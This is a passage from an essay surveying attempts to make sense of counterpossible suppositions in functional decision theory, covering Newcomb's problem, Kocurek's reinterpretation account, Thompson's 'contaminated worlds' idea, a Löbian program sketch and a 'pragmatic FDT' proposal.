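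We could make "f returns 'two'" true by letting "f" refer to another function that returns "two", and choosing a world where the agent uses that function and the predictor has examined it. The opaque box is then empty and the agent gets $1,000. But we could also make the sentence true by staying in the actual world and letting "two" mean what "one" means now, in which case the agent gets $1,000,000. Nobody would want the second interpretation, and Kocurek says only reasonable interpretations count and context determines which are reasonable. He accepts that the problem remains to this extent.

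| Account | What makes "f returns 'two'" true | Two-boxing pays $1,000 if |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible worlds | A world that breaks arithmetic or logic | The predictor's success counts for more than the actual contents of the box |
| Graphs with mathematical nodes | An intervention on the node for f's output | An arrow runs from that node to the prediction |
| Reinterpretation | A new meaning for "f" | The agent and the predictor's model of it both use the newly named function |

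Reinterpreting the name places the $1,000 payoff in the same possible world that the description picked out, and Leong's substitution of f′ for f leads to that world too. An agent that insists on using "my algorithm" as a name can therefore still find its payoff in a consistent world, as long as it allows that the name might have belonged to something else.

### Probabilities after an impossible supposition

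Schwarz's worry about probabilities applies to all three accounts. When an agent supposes that f returns "two", it presumably remains certain of the basic axioms of arithmetic. Those axioms, with the definition of f, imply that f returns "one". The agent is then certain of the premises but gives zero probability to a conclusion that follows from them, which violates the rules of probability. Yudkowsky and Soares had claimed that a theorem by James Joyce, which derives expected utility maximization from more basic rules for preferences and beliefs, also covers FDT. Schwarz points out that the theorem assumes coherent probabilities.

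Kocurek illustrates the problem with a plain contradiction. If we suppose "A and not A", that conjunction has probability 1. A conjunction can't be more probable than either of its parts, so "A" and "not A" each have probability 1. But the probabilities of a statement and its negation should add up to 1, and these add up to 2.

Kocurek answers that "not" has two meanings here, and he gives each its own symbol. The agent's "not" may behave strangely under a strange supposition. The theorist's "not", which is used to state the rules of probability, is classical, so "not A" holds wherever A doesn't. In the example, "A and not A" has probability 1 in the agent's sense of "not" and probability 0 in the theorist's, as the rules require. The agent's probabilities for A and "not A" no longer have to add up to 1, because that rule applies only to the theorist's "not".

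This answers the objection as far as the arithmetic of expected utility goes. To calculate a value for two-boxing, the agent needs a set of cases, probabilities for them that add up to 1, and a payoff in each case. It can have all of these even if some cases contain contradictions in the agent's own language. But the agent can then no longer rely on deduction within the supposition. It can be certain of the program E and of what f returns without being certain of what E pays. Kocurek shows that the probabilities can be coherent in the theorist's sense, but he doesn't prove Joyce's theorem for them.

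### Discarding the worlds that prove everything

In *Contaminated Worlds Theory*, an undated essay from 2025 or later, Jack Thompson tries to make use of the principle of explosion. He begins by showing that an impossible supposition could mean many things. If 6288 + 1048 were not 7336, perhaps the digits to the right of the equals sign would be in base 16, or perhaps addition would be the same except for this one sum. Even that small change would affect other sums, because 6288 + 1047 + 1 would still be 7336 if we added from left to right, but not if we first added 1047 and 1.

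If FDT in fact recommends one-boxing, "FDT recommends two-boxing" could likewise mean several things:

- FDT uses a different procedure for modelling alternatives.
- FDT is the same function except that it gives a different output in this one case.
- "FDT" refers to something else.
- FDT has the same definition, but the laws of logic are different.

Thompson also asks how a change in an abstract function would alter anything physical, given that agents and predictors are physical systems. The items on his list can lead to different payoffs. If FDT differs only in this one case, its recommendations in other problems stay the same, which answers Schwarz's question about them by stipulation. If FDT models alternatives differently, an agent who has followed it all her life may have a different history by the time she reaches the boxes. If the word refers to something else, the agent may still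 one-box.

Thompson uses Schwarz's own argument to get around the difficulty. If we suppose that FDT recommends something it doesn't in fact recommend, we can prove anything, including 0 = 1, but we can't if we suppose that it recommends what it actually does. Thompson calls the worlds in which everything is provable "contaminated". If we could identify and discard them all, only FDT's actual recommendation would remain. He takes the idea from a standard way of showing that a set of axioms is consistent, which is to find a single formula that they don't prove.

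But this test doesn't depend on the payoffs. If we apply it to the program A that returns "one" in Newcomb's problem, "A returns 'two'" leads to a contradiction, so we discard it and keep one-boxing. If we apply it to a program that returns "two", we discard one-boxing and keep two-boxing, although it pays only $1,000. In each case the test selects the output that the program already has, so a programmer can't use it to decide which program to write. Even a program that always took the worst option would pass.

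An agent can't use the test to make its choice either. One way of turning the idea into a program is to have the agent rule out two-boxing if it can prove that it won't two-box:

```
def A():
    if PA proves "A() does not return 'two'":
        return "one"
    else:
        return "two"
```

Suppose PA proves the statement in quotation marks. Then the program returns "one", so the statement is true. PA can formalize this reasoning, so by Löb's theorem it proves the statement, and the program one-boxes. But if we swap "one" and "two" throughout, the same argument shows that the program two-boxes. The outcome depends on which option the programmer chose to test, not on the money in the boxes. (Like the earlier programs, this one needs an oracle or an unlimited search.) The chicken rule has the agent do the opposite of what PA proves it will do, which keeps every option free of contradiction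 until the agent has compared the payoffs.

Thompson calls the idea speculative and says it probably won't work. His own reservations are about finding the contaminated worlds. FDT has no system of axioms yet, and failing to find a proof that a system is consistent doesn't show that it is inconsistent. Solving these problems would give us a reliable way to check what FDT recommends, but someone would first have to define FDT well enough to produce recommendations, including how it compares options.

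### Linking functions without supposing the impossible

The 2026 critique by Bentham's Bulldog prompted two further attempts to say what follows from an agent's output. A commenter on LessWrong imagined a prisoner's dilemma between twins in a red room and a blue room. One twin runs on a program in the language C. The other runs on the same program in a language that exchanges capital and small letters but is otherwise identical. The first twin assumes that FDT cooperates in its situation and works out what else must be true:

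1. Some sequence of computing steps leads FDT to cooperate in the red room.
2. If we exchange "red" and "blue" throughout that sequence, the steps are still valid, so FDT also cooperates in the blue room.
3. Translating a program from one language to the other never changes what it does, so the other twin cooperates.

Likewise, if FDT defects, both twins defect. The agent therefore cooperates. In this derivation, "FDT" remains a name, and each option still has a definite answer because the agent makes both assumptions before it knows which is true. The derivation also establishes the link between the twins, whereas reading "FDT" as a description requires assuming it. But the derivation requires a proof that the two programs match, so it doesn't extend to a brother who only thinks in a similar way. It also doesn't help an onlooker who has already seen FDT cooperate.

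*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (2026) gives up impossible suppositions altogether. It starts from William MacAskill's puzzle about a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign wherever ours shows none, and none wherever ours shows one. MacAskill argued that no objective fact settles whether the two run the same algorithm, since that depends on what the minus sign means to its users. This is awkward whether "my algorithm" is a name or a description, because both require the agent to be using some particular function. The pragmatic reply is that an agent needs to know only that a relabelling turns one calculator's outputs into the other's.

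A pragmatic FDT agent first works out what CDT recommends and how much it expects to gain from following it. It then looks for parts of the world whose inputs and outputs match its own under some relabelling, using ordinary methods such as comparing code or testing both processes on many inputs. For each likely match, it works out which way of responding to inputs would be best if the matching process responded likewise, allowing for the chance that the match isn't real. It adopts that way of responding if it expects to gain more than it would from following CDT. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor's simulation matches the agent, so the agent one-boxes. A gene that is only correlated with two-boxing doesn't match, so the agent two-boxes if the predictor looks only at the gene. The lesion in the smoking lesion problem doesn't match either, so the agent smokes.

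The proposal doesn't account for how its comparison with CDT depends on what the agent believes is in the opaque box. If the agent thinks the box is empty, two-boxing is worth $1,000 under CDT, and one-boxing looks better as long as the chance of a real match is above one in a thousand. But if the agent knows that it usually one-boxes and is certain that the box is full, two-boxing is worth $1,001,000 under CDT. That is more than one-boxing is worth even if the simulation is certain to match the agent, so the agent two-boxes. To avoid this, the agent would have to assume a match when it evaluates CDT's recommendation too. Two-boxing would then be worth $1,000, as it is for an ordinary FDT agent.

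A footnote to the essay contrasts this method with the traditional way to avoid explosion, which is to construct a nearest consistent world. The pragmatic agent instead follows fixed rules about what counts as its output and what counts as a match, and these rules stop its reasoning before it reaches a contradiction. The footnote also describes a case where the rules fail because a predictor rewards the agent for choosing its second-best option instead of its best.
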